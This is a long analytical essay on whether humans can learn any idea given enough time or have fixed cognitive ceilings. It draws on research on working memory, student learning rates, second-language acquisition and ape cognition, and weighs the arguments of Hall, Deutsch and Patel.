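The mathematics behind this objection is sound. A brain with finite memory has finitely many distinguishable states, and a device with finitely many states cannot run every program. Suppose a device with 1,000 states reads a row of opening brackets and then has to check that the same number of closing brackets follows. There are 1,001 possible rows of 1 to 1,001 opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave the device in the same state. If the same closing brackets then follow both rows, the device will give the same answer for both, even when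 the number matches only one of them. A device with more states can handle longer rows, but it will also fail at some length. By itself, then, neither a brain nor a laptop is a universal computer.

In practice, the number of states is rarely the obstacle. Someone who counts brackets in binary needs only 40 digits to keep track of a trillion of them, which is far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. People can also write things down, like the person with paper whom Turing took as his model, and they can get more paper until the universe runs out of matter to make it from.

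With enough paper, the part of the system that does the thinking can be very small. In 1962 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with seven states and four symbols. Its table has at most 28 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. With any program written on the paper, however complex, a patient person could carry it out by keeping the table on a card, remembering the machine's current state, and looking up one rule at a time.

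At one step per second, this person would complete about 1.7 billion steps in a lifetime. A computer that performs three billion steps per second would finish them in under a second. Computers therefore let people work out far more in a lifetime, but they add no new kind of calculation to what people can do with pencil and paper. The person also wouldn't learn much from the work, since someone could follow the 28 rules for years without knowing what the program was for.

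Griffiths (2020) notes in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that each person has to learn from less than a million hours of experience, using one brain whose contents can't be copied directly into another. He regards teaching, language and writing as ways around these limits. A student of the board game Go, for example, can study records of games played centuries ago, and so learn from more play than would fit into one life.

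### Ideas that must be held in mind all at once

Paper is most useful when a problem can be split into parts. If a person can understand an idea only by holding all of it in mind at once, more paper may not help, because the person can still look at only a small part of what is written at a time.

Working memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, estimated that it holds about four chunks in young adults who cannot rehearse or regroup the material. A chunk is anything that a person treats as a single unit. George Miller's better-known 1956 estimate was about seven.

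Counting chunks works better here than counting bits. *One Minute Every Moment*, an essay on working memory, notes that seven random digits contain about 23 bits and seven random letters about 33. If working memory had a fixed capacity in bits, people would remember noticeably fewer letters than digits, but they don't. The essay attributes this to people storing both in a form suited to everyday life, which wastes space in a memory experiment.

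A person can fit more into a chunk by learning a code. The twelve binary digits 001000110110, for example, are too many for most people to remember at a glance. Someone who knows binary can split them into 001, 000, 110 and 110 and read them as 1, 0, 6 and 6. That makes four chunks, or just one for someone who also knows the date of the Battle of Hastings. Working memory then holds little more than a label, and long-term memory supplies the rest. If there are four chunks at the top level and each chunk unpacks into four more, ten levels are enough to organise over a million items. But the person can still hold only a few in mind at a time, and must have learned every level beforehand.

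Chunking is harder when the parts of an idea all affect one another. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain (2005) asked participants to interpret graphs in which the effect of one factor depended on the others. For instance, how much people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones might depend on the flavour, and the effect of flavour might depend on the icing. Accuracy fell when the number of interacting factors rose from three to four, and with five, participants did no better than chance.

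That may be a fixed ceiling on what people can take in at a glance, but statisticians work with interactions of five factors. They hold some factors constant, compare the others on paper, name the resulting pattern, and then ask how that pattern changes when another factor changes. They can use the result to make correct predictions without seeing it all at once, much as the players in the four-dimensional mazes could find the entrance without picturing a hypercube.

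Discovery is a harder case than checking, because a person can check a theory one step at a time only after somebody has proposed it. If the only way to find a theory were to notice a pattern in ten factors at once, a person might never think of it, even with unlimited paper to work on. However, a person can try combinations systematically or have a computer do so. Nobody knows whether some theories are beyond the reach of all such methods, and an experiment on what people can take in unaided cannot settle the question.

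The Rubik's cube shows how people can get around a small memory. Researchers have used computers to show that every arrangement can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Nobody could memorise all these solutions, because there are about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements and a person takes in only 1.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits in a lifetime, which is less than one bit per arrangement. Griffiths describes how people instead solve the cube in stages, such as completing one side first, and learn between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of moves. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves, but their instructions fit in a short booklet.

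### Chess on a larger board

Mathematicians have proved that some problems have no quick method of solution. One is a version of chess played on a board with *n* rows and *n* columns, where *n* can be any number. Each side has one king, and the number of other pieces grows with the board. The problem is to determine whether White can force a win from a given position. Because the game is finite on any one board, a program could in principle find the answer by examining every position.

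Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein (1981), in *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n*, showed that no program can avoid an enormous amount of work on the hardest positions of large boards. The argument has two parts:

1. Some yes-or-no questions take exponential time to answer. A program that has exponential time can imitate each faster program on some input and then give the opposite answer, so no faster program can agree with it on every input.
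2. A program can quickly convert any question of this kind into a chess position on a large board, in which White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. A fast method for chess would therefore be a fast method for all these questions, which is impossible.

The result applies to chess without the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves with no capture or pawn move. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture about which problems are hard.

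Suppose the work doubles with each extra row, so a board with *n* rows takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. A board with 400 rows would then take about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup> steps. *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe can have performed no more than about 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations since it began. The real rate of growth may differ, but at any exponential rate, a large enough board would take more steps than the universe could have performed.

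Under the definitions used so far, this is still a rate limit, because a learner with enough time could solve any of these boards. The proof applies equally to every machine, so it is not evidence that humans in particular fall short. A person could still learn to play well on a board with 400 rows and solve many of its easier positions. But "enough time" can mean longer than the universe will last, so knowing that a learner could eventually do something may have no practical value.

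A single person runs out of time much earlier. Someone who lives to 80 could not finish a subject that took 200 years of study, even if each month of it were easy. A learner 1,000 times as fast would finish it in less than eleven weeks.

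## People who hit a wall in a subject

Hall concedes that many people hit a wall in mathematics, programming, music or some other subject. Their experience of a limit is awkward for his argument from experience. He answers that others had no trouble with any field, and names Leonardo da Vinci, Leibniz, Benjamin Franklin, James Clerk Maxwell and John von Neumann. These polymaths show that some human minds can master the subjects they mastered, but other people's minds might still differ from theirs in ways that limit what they can learn.

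Hall suggests that research scientists may lie above the universal level and the average person just below it, because our ancestors didn't need everyone to innovate. He adds that people like Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people couldn't have seen with any amount of time. If so, only a minority of humans are universal learners.

### An IQ of 140

Hall supports this suggestion with two numbers. He cites a web page on IQ scores for the claim that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and the US National Science Foundation for the figure that roughly 1 percent of people become scientists or engineers. He thinks the two agree.

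The numbers agree only loosely. On the usual IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 0.4 percent of people score above 140. Even if all of them became scientists or engineers, they would fill fewer than half of the positions. The figure of 140 also looks too high. When J. Gibson and P. Light tested scientists at Cambridge University in the 1960s, the average IQ was about 127 and the lowest scores were around 110.

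A closer match would not have identified a threshold either. The share of people who work in science depends on how many jobs governments and companies pay for. IQ scores rank people against one another, so if everyone became twice as quick to learn, the average would still be 100. Hall notes that IQ tests measure skills that correlate with innovative ability, not the ability itself.

To show that a threshold exists, Hall would need an example of something that people above it can eventually learn and people below it never can. His examples of genius are about discovering ideas, not learning them. Very few physics students could have discovered relativity, but thousands learn it every year.

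### Time as the measure of aptitude

A student may hit a wall because their ability has a fixed ceiling, or because they learn more slowly than the school timetable allows. Suppose a topic in algebra takes one student 10 hours and another 40, and the school allows 15. The second student moves on without learning it. The next topic builds on the first, so it takes that student even longer, and after a year or two nothing in the lessons makes sense. A student with a fixed ceiling would get much the same school reports.

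The psychologist John B. Carroll built a model of school learning around this idea in 1963. He defined aptitude as the time a learner needs to reach a given standard under good teaching, and made the degree of learning depend on a ratio:

degree of learning = time spent ÷ time needed

The slower student in the example spent 15 of the 40 hours needed, a ratio of 0.375. Poor teaching increases the time needed, especially for students who have trouble following instructions. The time spent depends on how long the school allows and how long the student is willing to keep trying. In Carroll's model, a fixed ceiling would mean that the time needed is infinite.

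Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist, concluded that schools should hold students to the same standard but let them take different amounts of time to reach it. In mastery learning, a teacher divides a course into units of a week or two and tests the students after each one. Students who score below the passing mark, often 80 or 90 percent, get extra help and take another test. Bloom reported in 1984 that the average student taught this way scored about one standard deviation above the average of an ordinary class, which is better than 84 percent of that class.

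Later reviews found smaller gains. Chen-Lin Kulik, James Kulik and Robert Bangert-Drowns pooled about a hundred trials in 1990 and found an average gain of half a standard deviation, enough to put the average student ahead of about 69 percent of an ordinary class. Robert Slavin (1987) counted only trials that lasted at least four weeks, and found a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation on tests the experimenters wrote and almost none on standardised tests. Extra time and help therefore get some students past a wall, but these trials were too short to show whether everyone would get past it.

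### Learning rates, one attempt at a time

Bloom also made a stronger claim, that under favourable conditions most students become very similar in how fast they learn. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) point out in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* that he gave no evidence for it. They had set out to find fast learners and study what those students did differently. Their 27 datasets covered 6,946 learners and about 1.3 million answers from educational software used in mathematics, science and language courses, from late elementary school to college.

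The researchers divided each course into small skills. To work out 30 − 2 × 8, for example, a student has to know to multiply first and how to subtract. Each question that used a skill counted as one attempt at it, and the software gave feedback on errors. A statistical model then estimated each student's starting level and gain per attempt, after allowing for differences between skills.

The model measures performance in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 50 percent equals log odds of 0, 73 percent equals 1, and 88 percent equals 2. This scale accounts for percentage points becoming harder to gain as accuracy approaches 100 percent. The typical gain was about 0.09 log odds per attempt.

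Students differed widely in where they started and much less in how fast they improved:

| Measure | Student at the 25th percentile | Student at the 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the start | 55% | 75% |
| Attempts to reach 80%, given that start and an average learning rate | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Gain from one attempt | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Attempts to reach 80%, given that learning rate and an average start | 7.9 | 6.9 |

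Koedinger and colleagues conclude that with good conditions and enough practice, learners "will master advanced level calculus", and that anyone can learn anything they want. Learning rates varied more in the language courses than in the mathematics and science courses. The researchers suggest that language courses rely more on rote memory, while a mathematics student who forgets a rule can often work it out another way.

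Several replications found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, used data from more than 15,000 students on six mathematics topics. They work for the company that makes the software, but they warn that some of the model's estimates were very uncertain. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) reports that the quartiles differed by 15 percentage points in initial knowledge but by only 0.26 points in learning rate. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* describes nearly parallel learning curves among chemistry students.

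### What the learning rates leave out

In *Critique of Paper*, the mathematics teacher Justin Skycak objects that the starting scores already include some learning. Students usually had a lesson or a reading before they used the software, and some people learn much more from a lesson than others. Skycak compares two students from the study's figures. One goes from 75 to 80 percent in about 3.5 attempts, a gain of 0.08 in log odds per attempt. The other goes from 55 to 80 percent in 13 attempts, a gain of 0.09. By this measure the second student learns slightly faster, despite needing almost four times as much practice.

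Koedinger and colleagues attribute the different starts to earlier practice, such as talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes. They propose testing this by counting such opportunities before a course begins and seeing whether they account for the starting scores. Without that count, the data fit both explanations. In Carroll's terms, though, the two students clearly differ in the time they need after the lesson.

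Estimated learning rates depend on which answers the model includes. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) fitted the same model to only the first ten attempts at each skill. The estimated spread in starting levels hardly changed, but the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent across 20 datasets. A rough calculation from their median figures suggests that a student one standard deviation above the average learns about 1.8 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it with all attempts included, and about 2.5 times as fast with only the first ten. One possible reason is that people improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so a line through 10 attempts is steeper than a line through 100. Another is that some software moves students on once they do well, so the amount of practice depends on how well a student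 is learning.

The model also cannot represent a ceiling. It fits a straight line in log odds, so any upward slope predicts accuracy arbitrarily close to 100 percent with enough practice. Lee and colleagues' second analysis is more informative because it separates out cases in which a student practised one skill more than ten times. In three of the nine datasets, all from elementary school fractions lessons, the average gain in these long sequences was practically zero. Some of these students may have already known the skill. Others may have been practising without getting better, which researchers call wheel-spinning. The records don't show whether a different explanation would have helped the students who weren't improving.

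A claim about calculus goes well beyond such data, because no one followed a struggling student from fractions to calculus. The students had usually met the requirements for their courses, and the software recorded only hours or weeks of practice on small skills. The study also did not cover children with disabilities, according to The Hechinger Report.

Skycak taught calculus to five 13- and 14-year-olds, who each answered about 4,000 questions. On the final exam, marked from 1 to 5, two scored 5, one scored 4 and two scored 2. Another student, who met Skycak for an hour a week, did about 400 problems and scored 5. Skycak thinks that people differ in how well they generalise, so mathematics becomes very hard for different people at different levels. But the two students in the class who scored 5 reached the same result as the weekly student after about ten times as much practice, so the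 difference between them was in how quickly they learned. The two who scored 2 may have reached a ceiling, or may have needed another year.

Some walls may come from a habit that a learner can change. *Individual Differences in Student Learning* reviews evidence that some people tend to memorise examples, while others look for the rule behind them. A student who memorises can do well while a subject has few kinds of problem, then fail when the problems become too varied. If that student can learn to look for rules, the wall is not a fixed ceiling.

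### Adults learning a second language

Better evidence for a ceiling comes from second languages. People who start a language as children are often hard to tell from native speakers, while many who start as adults still make grammatical mistakes after decades. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, studied 669,498 people who took an online English quiz. Their analysis used 95 questions on points of grammar such as tenses, passives and articles.

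Hartshorne and colleagues wanted to separate people's ability to learn grammar from the level they finally reach. Suppose that this ability drops sharply at 15 and that complete mastery takes ten years. Someone who starts at 7 then has only eight years before the drop and falls short of mastery. Final scores would be lower for everyone who started after the age of 5, even though nobody's ability had changed before 15. Their model therefore used each person's current age, age at first exposure and years of experience. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays roughly constant until 17.4 years and then declines steadily.

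Other researchers dispute the sharp turning point. *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022) reanalysed the data and found that a continuous decline fitted better for native speakers, bilinguals and people who moved early to an English-speaking country. But data from another 466,607 people again supported a sharp decline. Vanhove had earlier reanalysed two smaller datasets in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* (2013) and concluded that a critical period does not govern how age affects learning. The cause of the decline is also unclear. Joshua Tenenbaum told MIT News that it could be a biological change, or a social one such as leaving home and starting work.

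A decline in learning ability slows learning but doesn't set a ceiling unless the rate falls to zero. Hartshorne and colleagues note that a slower learner could in theory still reach perfect proficiency by persisting long enough. But people may not live that long. According to EL Gazette, the study found that learners take around 30 years to reach their best. At half that speed, someone who starts at 30 would reach their best at 90.

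*The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites studies in which every late learner fell slightly short of native speakers on detailed tests. A fixed ceiling could explain this, but so could slow learning over a limited lifetime. Even a small shortfall can be noticeable. Preschool children say things like "runned" in only about 0.75 percent of their utterances, yet adults find the mistake conspicuous.

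Even if adults have a fixed ceiling here, it may limit only fluent, automatic use, and they may still be able to learn the subject. An adult can learn that English speakers say "the Atlantic Ocean" but not "the Lake Ontario", explain the rule, and use it to correct written text, yet still get it wrong in conversation. Geniuses can have this limit too. Von Neumann, one of Hall's polymaths, moved to the United States in his twenties and kept a Hungarian accent.

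### Long practice in chess

In a 2007 study, Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed 104 chess players in Argentina. Some had become masters after about 3,000 hours of study and play, while others needed more than 23,000. A few had still not become masters after more than 25,000 hours.

The players estimated their own hours, and some may have spent them on casual games that taught them little. Still, the range is hard to explain by practice alone, and it is much wider than we would expect from Koedinger's learning rates. But a master's title depends on results against other players, so if everyone improved equally, most would still not be masters. The players who fell short had also learned a great deal of chess and could follow a master's game when someone explained the moves. They had a limit on how well they competed, which may or may not have come from a limit on what they could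 understand.

### Patel and Deutsch on literacy and twins

Deutsch holds that people are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that any being can. In the episode *David Deutsch* (2022), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how this could be true of people who struggle to read. Patel said that 21 to 24 percent of Americans had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, which he took to mean that they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could explain quantum computing.

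Deutsch agreed that severe brain damage can prevent someone from learning, but thought that a problem affecting 24 percent of people could not come from defective brains. He attributed it to what they know and want, which he called software. Some of his relatives had to emigrate, and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. But wanting to learn is not enough, because a person may lack the ideas that a subject builds on. He compared people who cannot read a licence with people from another culture, who would have to learn much more than a new vocabulary to understand quantum computers.

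The survey supports Deutsch more than Patel's summary suggests. According to *Adult Literacy in America*, the 1993 report on its results, many people at the lowest level could total a deposit slip, though others could not. A quarter of the group were immigrants who may have been just learning English, and 62 percent had not finished high school. These figures do not show that people at this level could learn quantum computing, but many of them had clearly had less chance to learn than most Americans.

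Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as when one person takes the test on two different days. Thomas Bouchard's 1990 Minnesota study found a correlation of about 0.7. Patel argued that inherited differences in the brain easily explain the twins' similar scores, while differences in knowledge and motivation do not, since the twins had different upbringings.

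Deutsch replied that researchers cannot control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that adults might unknowingly respond to some feature of the child's appearance. Identical twins would share that feature, so adults would treat them similarly. Patel objected that this requires a trait that no researcher has identified but that parents in different families reliably respond to. His objection is a good one. Deutsch gave no evidence for his possible explanation, and his general remark that correlations are everywhere does not explain one that several studies have found.

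But the twin studies provide little evidence about ceilings, because a correlation measures how closely the twins' scores go together, not how high they could rise. If good teaching raised every twin's score by 20 points, the correlation would stay the same. Genes could also affect how fast people learn without making any subject impossible for them to learn. Patel would then be right that people inherit differences in ability, but the universality hypothesis could still be true of them all. Deutsch himself allows that brains may differ in speed and memory.

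### Observations that would separate a ceiling from a slow rate

Researchers could learn more by continuing to teach people after a course would normally end. Suppose that half of a group master a topic within 20 hours, and that the researchers keep doubling the time for the rest. If the wall only limits how fast people learn, the number still stuck should keep shrinking, though perhaps slowly. If some people have a fixed ceiling, the number should level off above zero. No trial can last forever, but if the number stopped shrinking while those still stuck were trying hard, that would be strong evidence for a ceiling.

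The teachers would have to vary their methods, because repeating an explanation that has failed may only test the explanation, not the learner. They would check for missing background knowledge, let people use notes, and test them on new problems to rule out memorised answers. If Deutsch is right, people hit a wall because they lack some idea or motivation, and those without brain damage will get past it once teachers have dealt with the cause. If well-prepared and motivated people kept stalling at the same concept whichever method teachers used, that would count against his view.

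Identical twins would allow a more direct test. Researchers could find pairs in which both twins had given up on algebra, and teach one twin from each pair intensively for several years. If the taught twins learned algebra, the genes they share with their untaught twins could not have set a fixed ceiling below it. If learning times varied widely between pairs, but both twins in a pair took about the same time when taught, that would suggest an inherited difference in rate.

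## Why chimpanzees stop where they do, and whether humans also stop

Even people who give up on algebra learn far more than any chimpanzee does. Hall uses the gap between humans and other animals to argue both against and for universality.

Hall argues against the universality hypothesis by comparing humans with other animals. Every other animal that learns has a clear ceiling, even housecats, which house-train their kittens, so we should expect humans to have one too. Hall adds that people learn many things, such as a first language, in phases that come to an end.

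But Hall also argues that humans are unique. To show how differently humans and chimpanzees have fared despite being closely related, he puts the number of living chimpanzees at about 100,000 and calculates that as many humans are born in about eight hours. He credits human success to technology and concludes that our ancestors crossed a mental watershed by acquiring a general, unlimited learning ability.

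The argument from animals assumes that humans share whatever gives other animals their ceilings. Studying more species cannot establish this. For example, a naturalist who had examined every mammal except bats would have thousands of examples suggesting that mammals can't fly.

Small differences can compound, so very different results need not come from different kinds of mind. The argument from uniqueness assumes that they must, which is one of its two premises. Suppose one population ends each generation with 1 percent more skills than it inherited, while another forgets slightly faster than it invents and ends with 1 percent fewer. After 1,000 generations, the first has about 21,000 times as many skills as it started with, and the second has lost almost all of them.

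The other premise is that human minds have no ceiling. Hall gives no separate reason for this, and a mind with a fixed ceiling far above the chimpanzee's could also have invented farming and ships. A species' achievements also depend on when one looks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If people 100,000 years ago could learn as well as we can, anyone judging them by their few tools would have greatly underestimated their ability.

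### Neanderthals since 2007

Hall also compared humans with Neanderthals, a closer relative. He wrote that their brains were 10 percent bigger than ours, that their technology stayed essentially constant for 100,000 years, and that they disappeared within 6,000 years of our ancestors' arrival in Europe about 46,000 years ago. He inferred that Neanderthals had more specialised mental organs, while we had a general-purpose one.

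Evidence now contradicts the claim that Neanderthal technology stayed constant. About 176,000 years ago, Neanderthals broke off stalagmites deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France and arranged them in rings. At Abri du Maras, also in France, archaeologists found a scrap of three-ply cord roughly 50,000 years old. In 2023, Patrick Schmidt and colleagues analysed two lumps of birch tar, a glue, from Königsaue in Germany. They concluded that Neanderthals had made the tar underground with little air, using a method probably developed from simpler ones. Neanderthals may still have innovated more slowly than the people who replaced them. But early *Homo sapiens* in Africa also went through long periods of little change, so slow innovation is poor evidence of a different kind of mind.

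In 2010, Richard Green and colleagues published a draft Neanderthal genome showing that modern humans interbred with Neanderthals rather than simply replacing them. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get about 1 to 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Hall thought our ancestors must have out-competed Neanderthals, but in simulations by Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019), inbreeding and bad luck in small populations could be enough to cause extinction.

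Hall's dates have held up better. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, though modern humans may have reached France briefly as early as 54,000 years ago. Hall also said estimates of the overlap kept shrinking. In 2014, Tom Higham and colleagues estimated that the two groups overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years, although there is little evidence that they shared any one site for long. The figure for brain size is roughly right for people alive today, but humans of that period had brains about as large as those of Neanderthals. Nobody knows whether Neanderthals had language.

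Geneticists have looked for differences that might have affected learning. Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported in 2022 that the modern human version of the gene TKTL1 produces more brain cells in developing tissue than the Neanderthal version. Roberto Herai and colleagues replied that some living people carry the Neanderthal version. Hall's evidence no longer rules out that Neanderthals could learn as much as we can, though none of this shows that they did.

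### Teaching language to apes

In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace and colleagues raised a chimpanzee named Nim and taught him sign language. Nim learned about 125 signs, and his teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of them. But for a year and a half the average combination stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs long. The longest, at 16 signs, repeated a request for an orange. When Terrace studied the videos, he found that Nim often copied signs his teacher had just made.

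Apes in later projects reached a similar limit. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, report that apes with more than four years of language training average about 1.6 words per utterance, much like two-year-old children. By age three, children average three or four words.

In one comparison, a child and a bonobo named Kanzi both learned to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, while Kanzi's stayed at 1.15. Kanzi understood more than he produced, and could tell a request to put water in the Coke from a request to put Coke in the water. But he had trouble with requests to give someone two things at once.

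A plateau can end, as it did for the player who was stuck for over a hundred four-dimensional mazes. The apes' plateau is stronger evidence of a ceiling than that player's, because several apes with different teachers stopped at about the same point and stayed there for years. Their plateau doesn't show whether the apes lacked grammar, memory or interest.

### Blue then yellow

Apes' limits may start with trouble remembering what came first. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) showed four bonobos two coloured screens in a row. Two of the bonobos had to press the left button after blue then yellow, and the right button after any other combination of the two colours. The other two had the colours swapped. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos were still close to chance. Five students, whose instructions did not mention order,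 reached about 80 percent correct after an average of 22 trials.

Kanzi, one of the four, scored 61 to 63 percent on all four sequences, but these scores are weak evidence that he learned. After a mistake, the program repeated the same sequence until the bonobo pressed the correct button, and the repeats counted towards the score. A bonobo with no memory for order could guess and then switch buttons after each mistake. It would need one press half the time and two presses the other half, so it would average one correct press in every 1.5, or 67 percent.

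Two of the bonobos also had to remember a single colour and then pick it out from a pair. They were right 85 and 88 percent of the time with no delay, but only 55 and 53 percent after ten seconds. Lind and colleagues think animals remember recent events as fading traces, so the latest colour leaves the strongest trace but the animal does not store the order. An earlier analysis by three of the researchers found errors that fit this account in over 100 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals.

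Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, objected that seeing blue then yellow gives no sensible reason to choose the left button. They designed a task in which order had a physical effect. An experimenter put a ball of paper towel and some food into an upright tube that the animal could not see into. If the towel went in first, it stopped the food from falling through into a closed box, and the animal could get the food by pointing to the tube. No chimpanzee passed within 300 test trials, but one passed after 324. When the task lacked this causal link, children also had difficulty until the age of 10 or 11.

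Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) reply in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* that people still learned much faster than the one successful chimpanzee, and that fading memory traces might explain its success. This gap in learning speed does remain, but the children's results show that failing such a task doesn't necessarily mean a learner has a fixed ceiling, because a child who fails at eight may pass at eleven.

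Other results are mixed. *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?* found that two macaques and a language-trained bonobo learned to sort shapes but, unlike people, did not use an ambiguous shape's place in a sequence to interpret it. But *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports that monkeys can judge how well they remember which event came first, which suggests they have some memory for order.

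### Learning what nobody in the group had worked out

An animal may be able to learn things it would never discover. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that dispensed peanuts. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer back. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees managed it. They were clearly interested, since each group broke off the lid in the first week and ate the peanuts.

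The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to work the box, each after seeing at least nine successful attempts. Rachel learned after seeing only nine and went on to solve the box 926 times, while Renate saw 406 and never solved it. The experiment does not show whether Renate needed more time, a different demonstration or an ability she lacked. It also does not show whether the successful chimpanzees copied the whole sequence or picked up simpler hints, such as which parts mattered.

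Bumblebees did something similar in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024). To reach sugar water in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab. Three colonies without a trained bee had the closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, and no bee opened one. The trainers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab to get bees to push it. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps without that reward after foraging alongside a trained bee for at most 13.3 hours.

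A list of what a species invents therefore understates what it can learn. People also rely on others, and Bridges and colleagues note that nobody could work out how to split the atom from scratch in one lifetime. Some of the contrast that impressed Hall arises because people inherit much more from earlier generations than chimpanzees do. But demonstrations don't remove every limit. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn to make stone tools under six kinds of teaching.

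### A cat and a door handle

Deutsch doubts that the ability to create explanations comes in degrees. Patel gave him the example of a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to make a guess and test it. Patel suggested that it has a bounded form of creativity, and that humans could too.

Deutsch answered that an inherited program can deal with surroundings an animal has never met. A wolf chasing a rabbit can avoid trees in an arrangement it has never seen, and it doesn't need a theory of forests to do so. Similarly, the program that lets a cat jump on a branch could also let it jump on a door handle. On his account, the cat's ancestors needed only genes for a more general program, rather than the genes for opening doors that Patel could not imagine them acquiring.

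Deutsch's answer shows that one success is weak evidence of creativity. However, if he can credit an inherited program with any amount of flexibility, no animal's behaviour could count against his view. He did give one testable example, saying that a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself because dogs have no concept of making matters temporarily worse to get out. But in 2001 Péter Pongrácz and colleagues put food or a toy behind a V-shaped fence, so that dogs had to move away from the reward to reach it. The dogs learned to do this, and learned faster after watching a person do it.

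The cat may also have learned by trial and error. In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when they pulled a loop or pressed a lever. Their escape times fell gradually over many trials, and Thorndike concluded that successful movements had become habits. An experimenter could test Patel's cat by fitting a handle that works only when lifted. A cat that understood the mechanism should soon try something else, rather than keep jumping on the handle out of habit.

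Even if the cat passed, Patel's suggestion about humans would remain only a possibility. A cat with bounded creativity would prove that bounded creativity exists, but not that human creativity is bounded.

### More capacity without a new faculty

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that genetic changes increased how much information the human brain can store and pass between its parts in a given time, and that this improved memory, attention and learning together. Many psychologists have looked for one special ability behind human thought, such as grammar, imitation or understanding other minds, but in their view humans did not need a new ability of this kind.

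They predict that other animals will have some success at tasks once thought uniquely human, but will learn more slowly even on simple tasks. In one such task, an animal sees three wooden objects and must tip over the odd one to find food. Cantlon and Piantadosi give these results:

| Learners | Average trials to reach 90 percent correct |
|---|---|
| Children aged 6 | 96 |
| Children aged 3–5 | 203 |
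| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | still at chance after 4,800 |

These results favour a general difference, because a special talent for grammar or for reading other minds would help little with wooden blocks. But the results mostly measure rates. To explain why chimpanzees never learn some things, Cantlon and Piantadosi need to show how a difference in quantity can produce a ceiling.

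A learner that can hold only three letters in memory may see ABA, but it can't see that AB repeats in ABAB. Finding a pattern means finding a rule that is shorter than the data. The rule "repeat AB" is much shorter than a string of 100 letters, but no shorter than a string of three. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested a computer model that looks for such rules, and it began to find them only when it could hold more than four or five items. Below that level, even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise.

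Symbols can make up for some of the shortage. Suppose an animal sees two identical cups and has to choose between a pair of identical shoes and a pair of different toys. To match by sameness, it must compare two relations among four objects. Chimpanzees that had learned a token for "same" did better at these problems, perhaps because the token let them treat a pair as one item.

Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge one difficulty with the proposal, which is that capacity is hard to measure directly. Another is that after a year of practice, chimpanzees remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did. They fell behind only with six, when they scored 65 percent and people scored 80 percent. Having many brain cells is also not enough by itself. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues (2014) counted about 37 billion nerve cells in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot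 whale, more than humans have. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that density and connections matter more than the total.

Deutsch disagrees with them about what apes lack. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind, despite its smaller memory, because people use only part of theirs at any moment. If he is right, extra capacity alone would not have produced human thought.

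### When more memory stops opening new subjects

If more capacity let humans learn subjects that chimpanzees can't, still more capacity might allow a being to learn subjects that humans can't. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves write that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for people to comprehend. A being that could hold 40 items in mind, rather than the roughly four that people can, might immediately notice a rule that people would never suspect. People who tried to learn its subjects might make only limited progress, as Kanzi did with sentences.

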